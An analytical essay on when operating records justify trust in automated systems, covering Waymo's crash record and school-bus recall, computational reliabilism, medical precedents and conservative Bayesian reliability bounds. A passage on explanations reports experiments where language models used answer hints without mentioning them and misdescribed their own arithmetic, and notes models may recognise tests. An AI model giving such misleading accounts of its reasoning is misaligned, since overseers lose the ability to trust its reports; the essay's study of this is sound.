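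If the monitor never fails, the missing detail does not matter and both assessors need the same number of decisions. But if it fails once after about 900 billion successes, the assessor who knows the type of failure needs about ten trillion more successes to regain 95 per cent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the other assessor needs. If the assessor who knows the type cannot put any lower limit on how rarely a good monitor makes each type of error, no number of further successes is enough.

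A simpler calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a good monitor fails once in a million decisions, nearly always with a false alarm, and misses a danger once in a billion decisions. A bad monitor fails once in 100,000 decisions, and half its failures are missed dangers. The bad monitor is ten times as likely to produce a failure of unknown type, and about 256,000 further successes would offset that evidence. If the log records the failure as a missed danger, the bad monitor is 5,000 times as likely to have produced it, and offsetting that evidence would take about 946,000 further successes.

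So the assessor with less information can end up more confident, despite using a method designed to be cautious. To avoid this, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest result.

Their figures illustrate the effect and do not describe a real car. The main model assumes that decisions are independent and the software does not change, and it does not convert decisions into miles or injuries. It also assumes that someone has labelled every decision correctly, which can be hard. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, that does not show that braking was necessary, so an analyst has to simulate what would have happened without it. The result still supports Waymo's practice of publishing crash counts by type and severity as well as in total.

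### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after one of the cars drove around a bus in Atlanta while students were getting off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the failure. The software already had a feature that kept the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, when a release dated 20 August changed how it predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off. The feature and the change may each have seemed reasonable, but together they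 caused a failure that Waymo says had not appeared before that release.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent, identified the behaviour in October and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

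The relevant demand is an encounter with a stopped school bus, so violations should be counted per encounter. Counted per mile, the 12 citations in those seven weeks look negligible beside the injury figures, at less than one per million miles. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars handled thousands of encounters with school buses a week. If there were 2,000 a week, the 12 citations would mean about one violation in 1,200 encounters. The true rate could have been higher, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone sees and reports it. In Austin, cameras mounted on the buses caught violations that a crash count would have missed.

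The update did not end the violations. The Austin school district had documented 19 by December and 23 by late January, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the board's preliminary findings on a 12 January incident, which point to a different cause. The car stopped and prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. An assessor therefore has to test the car together with the people who advise it.

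NHTSA later opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Although the fix was based on a plausible explanation of the mechanism, it still needed operational evidence that it worked.

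Waymo also maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true, since six vehicles passed the bus in the January incident and only one was Waymo's. But the law prohibits passing a stopped school bus regardless of how often other drivers do it. A comparison with human drivers can support a claim that the cars reduce harm overall, but to judge whether they obey a particular rule, an assessor has to count violations of that rule.

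### What the record supports

On surface streets in the five areas, Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average local driver. Plausible errors in the benchmark or moderate clustering of crashes could not explain a difference this large. The evidence on serious injuries is also favourable but is based on about three crashes. The record does not yet support a comparison with human drivers on deaths, or on driving on freeways or in snow.

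The claim applies to the pooled record of many software versions. The steady results from 56.7 million to 271.3 million miles give some reason to expect the next version to do about as well, if Waymo keeps developing and checking its software in a similar way. A single release could still introduce another failure like the one with school buses and spread it to thousands of cars within weeks. To decide that a release is safe enough, Waymo relies on a safety case prepared before release rather than on the crash record.

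Even these limited conclusions depend on conditions that are mostly missing for a general-purpose language model. Waymo can measure exposure in miles, but conversations are not a comparable unit, since one may contain a single trivial question and another a week of delegated work. A wrong answer may leave no trace, whereas a crash usually leaves damage, an injured person and a legal duty to report it. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways while engineers investigate a fault, but a developer cannot so easily stop a general-purpose model from answering one kind of question.

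The human comparison is perhaps the hardest to reproduce, because nobody records how often people give harmful advice across everything that users ask a model. A company with a narrower service could make its own comparison. For the billing assistant, it could give the same random sample of disputes to the model and to experienced staff, and have reviewers judge both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them. The results would support a claim about billing disputes, just as Waymo's record supports a claim about surface streets in five areas.

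## Whether justified trust requires a causal account

Someone who doesn't know how Waymo's cars recognise a pedestrian can still find the company's injury record persuasive. But anyone who accepts that record as evidence of safety on surface streets and not in snow is relying on a belief about what makes driving harder. Philosophers and safety engineers disagree about how much knowledge of this kind justified trust requires. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing an account of how a system works with an account of the conditions that affect whether it fails.

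### Calculations too long to check

Mathematicians can justify a result by checking its proof line by line. As the philosopher Juan Durán explains, Paul Humphreys argued that no human can examine every step of a large computer simulation. Humphreys called such calculations epistemically opaque. If justified belief required someone to check every step, climate scientists would have no grounds for believing their simulations.

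In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) reject the requirement for a causal account. They build on process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck. Durán and Formanek's view, which they call computational reliabilism, is that a simulation can be a reliable process in this sense, and that researchers can establish its reliability without following the steps inside it.

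To assess a program's reliability, engineers verify that it solves its equations correctly, compare its output with measurements, and check whether differently built models give the same result. They also draw on the history of which methods have worked and on expert judgement, though Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement a rather weak source of evidence on its own.

Goldman's theory does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Customers could be justified in trusting the billing assistant simply because it rarely fails, even if no one had ever tested it. This is little use to a regulator, who needs a claim that someone can defend. Durán and Formanek therefore add that researchers must have reasons to trust their checks. For example, a simulation that uses random numbers is only as trustworthy as the generator that supplies them. They admit they cannot say where this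 chain of checks ends.

### A face classifier with a good score

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning. On this account, an assessor should consider a system's technical performance, whether it draws on sound scientific concepts and expert knowledge, and how research communities have received its results. A reliable system must tend to be right across an appropriate range of cases, so reliability is more than a track record.

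His example of a system without this support is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The network had a 0.954 chance (its AUC) of rating a random photo from the criminal group as more criminal than a random photo from the other group. Durán treats this as 95 per cent accuracy, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had evidently learned some real difference between the two sets of photos.

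The test could not show what that difference was. Critics soon pointed out that in Wu and Zhang's published examples, the non-criminals wore white collars and seemed to be smiling slightly. A network that had learned to detect collars or smiles could have scored just as well on more photos from the same sources.

Even if the 95 per cent accuracy were genuine, the network's "criminal" labels would be less reliable on the street than in the test. Suppose that it classified 95 per cent of each group correctly. About four in ten of the test photos belonged to the criminal group, so 93 per cent of the photos it labelled criminal would be labelled correctly. In a population where only one person in a hundred belonged to that group, the figure would be 16 per cent. An assessor can work this out without examining the network's internals, but must know how the two populations differ.

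Durán concludes that high accuracy gave Wu and Zhang no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal. He thinks studying the network's internal functions would not have helped either, because those functions had produced the verdict. They lacked knowledge about crime, which depends on laws and social circumstances. Computational reliabilism therefore gives less support to trust based on a track record alone than its name suggests. It does not require an account of the model's mechanism, but it does require considerable knowledge of the subject and of how people built and tested the system.

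The theory also fits claims about overall reliability better than claims about safety, because a process can be right nearly all the time and still make rare errors with grave consequences. Durán credits this problem to Humphreys. To support a safety claim, the assessor has to set a limit on those errors specifically. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that accounts of opacity, such as Durán and Formanek's, do not also deal with the question of agency when scientists depend on machines for their knowledge.

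### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies computational reliabilism to medical AI and argues that doctors have reason to trust a reliable system's results even if the system isn't transparent. Other defenders of opaque models reach the same conclusion from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin from 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not explain how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century and are still uncertain why it works.

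Plausible explanations have misled doctors. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue made a recurrence less likely. Trials later showed that patients survived just as long after smaller operations. In the 1990s, American researchers gave beta-carotene and vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting the supplements to protect them. They stopped the trial early because participants taking the supplements were developing 28 per cent more lung cancers than those on placebo.

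The argument is that doctors often know that a treatment works before they know why, that their theories of why are frequently wrong, and that careful trials are better evidence than theories. So a hospital should require proof that a diagnostic model is accurate at a specified task, but should not insist on an explanation. A rule that favoured explainable models over more accurate ones would harm patients whose illnesses the explainable models missed.

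The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, though not always for the reasons critics give. Critics often object that trials randomise and operating records do not, but measuring a model's error rate requires a different kind of randomness. Assigning patients to a drug or a placebo at random makes the two groups alike on average in every other respect, so a difference in outcome is evidence that the drug caused it. An assessor who only wants to know how often a model is wrong needs a random sample of real demands instead of a control group. Drug trials seldom have an equivalent, since volunteers often differ from ordinary patients, so a well-sampled operational test is better than a trial in this respect. An ordinary field record usually has neither random assignment nor random sampling.

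The lack of an experiment matters once people use a model to decide what to do. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues described models for predicting deaths from pneumonia that had learned to rate patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and most of them survived. A hospital that sent them home based on the prediction would have removed the care that made it accurate. More records collected under the old practice would only have confirmed the low rating. To see the danger, someone had to know how hospitals treated patients with asthma, but not how the model arrived at its score.

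Patients respond to being treated, contrary to the further objection that a patient's body does not adapt to the trial. This is why researchers use placebos and conceal who has received which pill. Testers have no equally dependable way to conceal a test from a model that can recognise one. A better contrast between drugs and learned systems is whether one version's test results can be carried over to another. American regulators approve a generic drug without repeating the original trials if it produces nearly the same concentration in the blood, because pharmacologists have good reason to think that the same molecule at the same concentration will have the same effects. Developers have no similar measurement for a retrained model that would let them carry over the old version's record.

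Doctors who did not know aspirin's mechanism still knew roughly how its effect depends on the dose, how long it lasts, and that what relieves pain in one adult will probably relieve it in another. For a language model, the corresponding knowledge is often missing or surprising, as Sclar and colleagues found when they changed only the format of a prompt. Medicine thus offers good precedents for trusting something without knowing its mechanism, but they come from a field where people already know a lot about what else makes a difference.

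### Running a model at will

Shen (2022) goes further in *Trust in AI*, arguing that anyone who can run a model as often as they like has what they need to decide whether to trust it, and that looking inside is neither necessary nor enough. Shen points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that people with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand until they come to trust the device.

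Shen describes trust as a contract that specifies the tasks, the data distribution and what counts as success. The appropriate degree of trust is the probability that the model will fulfil the contract, given all the evidence about its behaviour. Testers who have plenty of independent samples from the contract's distribution can estimate the model's performance directly. The results carry over to other times and places because Shen treats a model as a deterministic function without memory, counting its random choices as part of the input.

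That premise fits a fixed model that starts each session afresh better than it fits an assistant with memory. Even for the fixed model, determinism guarantees only that the same input will get the same answer, and most conversations are new.

Justified trust in how the model will handle new conversations depends on whether the test data resemble those in the contract. Shen accepts that testers often lack such data and must infer the model's behaviour from other evidence, including mathematical proofs linking its design to its behaviour. But testers cannot learn how relevant that evidence is by running the model more often, because someone has to judge which differences between the test and the contract matter.

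Running a model at will is nevertheless much more informative than keeping a log of its use, because testers can change one feature of an input and see what happens. A company cannot do this with a million logged conversations from versions its supplier has withdrawn. Shen also concedes that looking inside the model can reduce the amount of data testers need and can help when people find it hard to say exactly what they want from it.

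### Why safety engineers ask for understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the strongest engineering argument that operational testing is not enough. They use "assurance" to mean justifying a claim that a harmful behaviour will happen no more often than a stated limit. For a catastrophic failure in an airliner, the limit is about one in a billion hours, which no feasible test can confirm. Yet aircraft are certified, and their safety record suggests that this is reasonable. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the confidence testing can't provide comes from studying how engineers designed and built the system, until there is good reason to believe it has few or no faults.

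This requires what they call "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, its hazards and how its design deals with them. They consider this currently infeasible for systems based on machine learning, whose behaviour comes from experiment on a large but limited set of examples. They therefore advise designers to trust machine-learning components as little as possible and to surround them with simpler guards.

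The argument is stronger the rarer failures must be. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that at modest levels of risk, operating experience and statistical tests can be combined with fairly modest analysis. They suggest weak assurance might correspond to a failure rate of about one in a thousand, and modest assurance to one in a million. By that scale, a billing assistant that may fail in up to 2.5 per cent of disputes needs far less scrutiny than a flight control system.

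They add that, even at one in a thousand, a test supports a prediction only if the future will be like the past. Checking this means analysing the software, the other components and the test equipment for anything that changes with time, such as data that accumulate in memory. The engineers who do this look inside the system to find out which conditions affect it.

Demanding understanding can also backfire. Ladkin describes a colleague whose company makes sensors for safety-critical processes. The sensors' software has not caused a failure in decades, but it was written before IEC 61508 existed. The nominal solution under the standard is to rewrite the software using the approved methods and install it in the old sensors. The company would then have better documentation of the software's development, but it would have replaced a program that has decades of good service with one that has hardly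 any. Ladkin thinks it is more sensible to keep using the old program.

### Evidence that something is a cause

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that causal claims in the health sciences need evidence both that the supposed cause is associated with the effect and that a mechanism connects them. Without evidence of a mechanism, the association might come from some third factor. For example, people who carry lighters get more lung cancer, but there is no plausible mechanism by which carrying a lighter would cause it.

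Causal knowledge and testing can work together. In the search for Covid-19 treatments, a drug's mechanism helped researchers choose it as a candidate, and trials established its benefit. In early 2020, as Durán recounts, researchers used a search system called BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might help. They found baricitinib, an arthritis drug that acts on proteins involved in inflammation and in the virus's entry into cells. That was a reason to try the drug, but not enough to prescribe it widely. In the British RECOVERY trial, 12 per cent of the hospital patients who received it died within four weeks, compared with 14 per cent of those who did not.

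But insisting on a mechanism can do harm. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate fell from about 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June. He could not explain what the washing removed in terms later scientists would accept, and many colleagues dismissed his results. Some defenders of the Russo-Williamson thesis avoid this problem by asking only for evidence that some mechanism exists, whatever its details. Any neural network trivially meets that condition, since a computer calculates each of its answers somehow.

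The thesis applies only indirectly to a claim about reliability. "This assistant fails in fewer than 2.5 per cent of billing disputes" describes how often failures occur, not what causes them. The company makes a causal claim when it moves the assistant to another country and says that the change of customers will make no difference. If everyone in the first country wrote in the same language, the good record there cannot show whether failures vary with language. The company would need either a test in the new country or some knowledge of how language affects the model.

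### What makes a record relevant

Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that past observations always fit more than one pattern. He called something "grue" if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet the two descriptions lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined later. Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because it has a long history of successful use in predictions and "grue" has none.

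The billing assistant's record raises the same problem. Suppose the company will issue a new price list in January. The assistant may answer billing questions correctly in general, or only under the old list, and the million good conversations fit both hypotheses equally well. An assessor who first thought the second hypothesis a tenth as likely as the first should still think so after a million successes, because both hypotheses predicted every one of them. The assessor could settle the matter by testing the assistant with the new list, which requires suspecting that prices matter but not knowing the model's parameters.

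Drawing tests at random removes much of the difficulty when the demands form a fixed population. If some demands differ from the rest, a random sample will include them in about the right proportion, but testers cannot sample demands that have not yet occurred.

The philosopher John Norton goes further and denies that there is any general rule for extending a record. In his material theory of induction, particular facts about the subject justify each inference. Chemists who find that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a pure element generally share their physical properties. An inference of the same form from a few samples of wax that melt at 91°C is not justified, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

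On Norton's view, 5,000 successful tests of a reactor protection system support a prediction because of facts about the system, such as its return to the same state after each test. Some facts of this kind hold for language models too. Two copies with the same parameters will behave almost identically, so a test of one is a test of the other. But no known fact guarantees that a model will answer two phrasings of the same question equally well.

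The background facts in Norton's theory need not describe a mechanism. Chemists knew that pure elements have steady melting points long before physicists could explain this in terms of atoms. His theory therefore supports the view that a record can justify trust only with background knowledge, but it doesn't show that an assessor must understand the system's inner workings. Critics object that people also learn these background facts by induction, which seems to start a regress. Norton replies that the facts support one another in a network and that none has to come first.

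A similar question arises when an assessor decides which failure rate applies to a particular case. Ladkin asks how likely a healthy man of 60 is to die while taking two steps forward. Death is almost certain if he is standing on the parapet of a 50-storey building, and very unlikely if he is on his own lawn. At a tram stop, the risk depends on whether a tram is coming. The man belongs to many groups with different death rates, and philosophers call the choice between them the reference-class problem.

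Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics, but narrow groups soon run short of data. Suppose a customer writes to the billing assistant in Portuguese, from a phone, about a bundled contract. If the records contain only three earlier disputes like that, all handled correctly, the failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The assessor can get a useful figure only by ignoring some of these features. The assessor can probably ignore the phone safely but not the language, but deciding this requires a judgement about what affects the model.

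Reliabilists also face this problem, which philosophers call the generality problem. We could describe the process that produced an answer as "a language model", "this version of this model" or "this version answering in Portuguese". Each description may have a different success rate, and Goldman's theory does not by itself determine which rate matters for whether the customer's belief is justified.

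### Knowing the conditions and not the mechanism

These arguments suggest that an assessor can rely on a system's record without knowing how the system works, but must have good reason to think that the conditions that affect failure will stay the same.

Thalidomide shows that doctors can learn when a drug causes harm without knowing how it does so. A German company sold it from 1957 as a sedative that seemed remarkably safe in adults, but it caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. Doctors made the connection in 1961 and could then avoid the harm by keeping the drug away from pregnant women. Researchers didn't identify the protein through which it acts until almost fifty years later.

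Ladkin's coin company needs the same kind of knowledge before it can say whether its indoor tests apply to the beer garden. How people toss the coin may matter too, since someone who always uses the same speed and spin might get less random results. The company can vouch for its coins only in what are, in Ladkin's words, "believed to be all the causal circumstances". More testing would not remove the need to judge which circumstances are causal, because the company has to choose which ones to vary before it starts.

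A developer's belief about what a system depends on can be wrong. The assessors who switched on a GPS jammer found a dependence that the software's own developer had ruled out. Ladkin repeats a similar story from a book by Hobbs about a ship that sailed through an area of the North Sea where experimenters were jamming GPS. The ship's radar stopped working, among other things. Its manufacturer assured the experimenters that the radar did not use GPS, but they then asked the makers of its parts and found one small component that took its timing from GPS signals.

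In both cases, an experiment from outside revealed the condition, and the people who knew the design best were wrong. This supports Shen's preference for running the system. But the experimenters also knew enough about electronics to suspect satellite signals, and they learned why the radar had failed by asking about its parts. Ladkin and Littlewood require "very high assurance in the absence of confounding factors" before a record can justify a reliability claim. They give no procedure for reaching that assurance and call it a matter of engineering skill.

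### Finding the conditions for a learned model

It is easier to list what can affect a language model than what can affect a radar. Apart from its fixed parameters, a language model's answer depends almost entirely on the text and images it receives, random choices between words, and small numerical differences between servers. A satellite signal can affect the model only if another program passes the signal on. An engineer can list all of these channels and close some of them, for instance by not telling the model the date.

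It is hard to know which features of the text matter. With conventional software, engineers can often rule features out by reading the code. If a program depends on the date, Ladkin says, they usually try to separate the part that uses the date from the part that does not. They analyse the first part directly and can then test the second statistically. A language model can't be separated this way, because any word in the conversation may affect any word of the answer.

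Testers can still learn a good deal by experiment. Suppose they suspect that ten features affect the system's behaviour, such as the customer's language, the length of the message and whether it mentions a second contract. They write test conversations, tossing a coin to decide whether to include each feature. Any particular combination of all ten appears in about one conversation in 1,024, so about 3,100 conversations give a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. In real use the same combination might appear once in a million conversations. Effects that depend on only two or three features would show up much sooner. This method requires no knowledge of the mechanism, and it can detect strong interactions that nobody predicted.

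Testing from a list of features works only for the features on the list. Before seeing the photos, no one would have listed white collars among the things that make a face look criminal. Testers can lengthen the list by studying past failures, having people with different backgrounds write the test messages, and taking a random sample of real traffic. The sample will not help with features that are about to become more common.

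Sometimes a condition can be noticed only by looking inside the system. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of Linux, which deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared when it starts and uses the leftover contents to help generate random numbers. According to a story they repeat, someone took this for an oversight and added code to clear the memory, after which the random-number generator stopped working properly. A tester who restarted the computer before every trial would have wrongly assumed that each trial began from the same state, and thousands of successful restarts would not have revealed the mistake.

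Random samples and experiments with suspected features can often adequately establish the conditions under which a learned model is reliable, provided the task is narrow and the tolerable failure rate is around one in a hundred. When failures must be very rare or the uses are open-ended, there are too many possible features to test through behavior alone, and some knowledge of the mechanism would help narrow them down.

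### Explanations that may be wrong

That help is worth having only if the explanations are correct. Shen warns that people who want an explanation so they can trust a model first have to decide whether to trust the explanation.

A 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues supports the warning. They examined methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. When they replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, some of the methods produced almost the same highlights as before, so those highlights could not have been explaining anything the network had learned.

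A model's own account of its reasoning can be misleading too. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Both models are old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Some methods examine a model more deeply by tracing its internal calculations. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used one in 2025 to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Tracing gave a more credible account than the model's own, but the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only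 about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

People's understanding of explanations is another weak point. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) describes the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Reviewers may mistake a fluent report for real insight, especially if software wrote it. The illusion is just as possible with conventional software, as the radar manufacturer discovered.

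The reply is that an explanation does not have to be complete or accepted on faith. Bloomfield follows the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that scientists understand things through simplified models that are "true enough" for their purpose. Researchers can test whether an explanation is true enough by using it to make a prediction that might fail. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their tracing suggested that the model first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. When they replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento.

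A sceptic can rightly respond that if experiments have to confirm the explanation, testers can sometimes skip it and just experiment on the model. But an explanation can direct testers to cases that a random sample would rarely include. Suppose researchers conclude from a model's activations that it confuses the fees in bundled contracts, which come up in one conversation in 200. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about five of these. If the model fails on a fifth of all conversations about bundled contracts, the sample has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such failure. Testers who used the explanation could collect 300 conversations about bundled contracts and would expect about 60 failures. If the explanation was wrong, they would have wasted 300 tests.

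The risk is greater when an explanation is reassuring. If researchers wrongly conclude that the customer's language has no effect and testers then stop sampling other languages, the tests will miss any failures in those languages. Before an explanation can justify leaving tests out, the method behind it needs a track record on models whose faults the researchers already know. Donnelly and colleagues ran such a trial with a trained-in symbol, and the methods for reading activations failed. On present evidence, an explanation of a language model is a good reason to add tests but not to omit them.

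## Combining operating evidence with other grounds for confidence

Assessors usually know something about a system besides its operating record. At Sizewell B, they knew how the supplier had built the software, and that a hard-wired system could shut down the reactor without it. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn that assessors can seldom justify one. An assessor who picks a distribution for mathematical convenience adds beliefs that no evidence supports, and if the tests produce few or no failures, those beliefs can determine the result.

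### The worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that evidence can support, such as being 80 per cent sure that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

In the simplest version, the assessor states a single number, θ, the probability that the system has no faults relevant to the claim. A system with such faults fails on each demand with an unknown probability p. Let x stand for (1 − p)^n, the chance that a faulty system passes n demands. After n successes, the chance of at least one failure in the next n is

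(1 − θ)·x·(1 − x) / (θ + (1 − θ)·x)

The numerator is the probability that the system is faulty, passes the first n demands and fails during the next n. The denominator is the probability that the system passes the first n, whether or not it is faulty.

The assessor does not know p, so the method looks for the value that makes this fraction largest. Setting its derivative with respect to x to zero gives

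(1 − θ)x² + 2θx − θ = 0, so x = √θ / (1 + √θ)

Putting this value back into the fraction gives a worst case of

(1 − √θ) / (1 + √θ)

Even if p could have a range of values, each with its own probability, the answer would be a weighted average of the fraction's values at those points, so it could not exceed the fraction's maximum.

| Prior probability of no relevant faults (θ) | Worst-case chance of a failure in the next n demands |
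|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.25% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0 | Approaches 100% |

The worst value of p is an intermediate one, about 1 in 1,400 for θ = 0.9 and 1,000 successful tests. A much less reliable system would probably have failed already, and a much more reliable one would probably survive the next 1,000 demands too. If θ is 0, the assessor might be considering only terrible systems, and would then have to conclude that one of them had passed the tests by luck.

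Even a modest θ is useful. If θ is about 11 per cent, the chance of another n successes is at least one half, which is roughly the chance a uniform prior gives.

### How much the tests add

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an assessor who is 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults can expect another 10n hours without a failure after n hours without one. The formula supports this, but most of the confidence was there before the tests. With θ = 0.95, the chance of failure over any period is at most 5 per cent before any testing. After n successful hours, the worst case falls to 1.3 per cent for the next n hours, but only to 3.6 per cent for the next 10n.

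Bloomfield and Rushby use the rule to justify putting a system into service gradually, which they call bootstrapping. An aircraft type may need assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime, but the few aircraft flying in the first year might need only 100,000. Testing for 10,000 hours would support that, and each year's experience would then support a larger fleet in the next. The first passengers bear more risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the start. They also require the assessor to deal with software updates and changes in use. If a provider replaced its language model every month, experience with one version would not support confidence in the next unless other evidence connected the two.

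Few people would claim that a learned system has no faults, so its assessor needs to start from a weaker belief. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) let the assessor divide the possible failure probabilities into intervals and state how likely each interval is. They find the lowest chance of surviving a given number of future demands that is consistent with those beliefs and the operating record, which may include failures. In the worst case, all the probability in each interval sits at a single point. As the assessor uses more and narrower intervals, this lower bound approaches the chance given by a fully specified prior.

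Suppose that an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and the system then passes 10,000 tests. Under this method, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 demands could be as high as about 12 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent if the assessor had been 90 per cent sure that the system had no faults. Most of the difference arises because a system that meets the one-in-100,000 limit can still fail. If the limit is one in 10 million instead, the worst case is 2.7 per cent. The method can therefore help even when the system is not perfect, but the assessor must have grounds for believing that the system is much more reliable than the tests alone could show.

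Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior can be conservative for one claim and not for another. With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 successes, the worst prior for predicting the next 1,000 demands puts all the doubt at a failure rate of 1 in 1,400. An assessor who reused that prior would be 100 per cent sure that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, because the prior rules out any rate above 1 in 1,400. The worst prior for that second claim puts the doubt just above 1 in 1,000 and gives 96 per cent confidence. The assessor therefore has to find the worst prior again whenever the claim changes.

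The calculation still depends on the usual premises, including that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao found that a small doubt about independence could greatly weaken the conclusion.

### Prior confidence in automated cars

Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied the method to RAND's calculation that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The researchers supposed that a company had aimed for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, and that before road testing it was 90 per cent sure it had succeeded. The company would then need only 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. If it had been 10 per cent sure before testing, it would need 476 million.

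The calculation is easiest to follow with odds. The worst case puts all the doubt just above the human death rate, since cars only slightly worse than human drivers are the hardest to detect. Let p be the human rate and ε the much lower target rate. After n miles without a death,

odds that the cars are good = θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

A prior confidence of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1, and 95 per cent means 19 to 1, so the test miles only have to slightly more than double the odds. Starting from even odds, reaching 95 per cent would take about 273 million miles, almost exactly the RAND figure. The two kinds of confidence mean different things, but the similarity gives some idea of how much driving the 90 per cent belief replaces.

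The reduction in required miles disappears if someone dies, because by the same method one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The assessor has said only that good cars have a death rate at or below the target, and that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. In the worst case, the good cars are so safe that a death is almost impossible, so a death is strong evidence that these cars are not among them. A justified statement about how safe the good cars could plausibly be would lower the requirement after a death.

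No number of miles can support a claim stricter than the target, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to cars that change during testing or move to a new environment. In these cases, the assessor states a belief about how the old and new crash rates are related. They also advised against basing safety decisions on a fall in disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software, although companies have often cited this trend as a sign of progress. Drivers who come to trust a car may intervene less often even when they should.

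### Where a prior for a learned model could come from

The 2020 study suggests estimating θ from how many earlier systems that passed the same checks later proved free of safety faults. For automated cars, it also mentions simulations and a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Such a subsystem gives confidence in the car mainly because the subsystem itself is not learned.

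Bloomfield and Rushby find it hard to justify such a prior for the learned part, since developers can do little to control or inspect what a model learns. Training records help with some claims. A developer who fears racial bias in lending decisions could remove race from the training data, but the model may infer it from postal codes. Assigning race at random during training may work better. A company that builds its service on someone else's language model can do neither, but it can submit each case several times with a different race and compare the decisions. This provides direct but limited evidence about one kind of fault.

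Robustness checks have a similar limit. Mathematical methods can sometimes prove that small changes to an input will not change a network's answer, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby, they work only for fairly simple systems. The proof also does not show that the answer is right, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a customer's question is still robust.

Interpretability could provide the strongest support, because it might show why a kind of failure cannot happen. Its methods are currently too unreliable on language models to deserve much weight in a prior.

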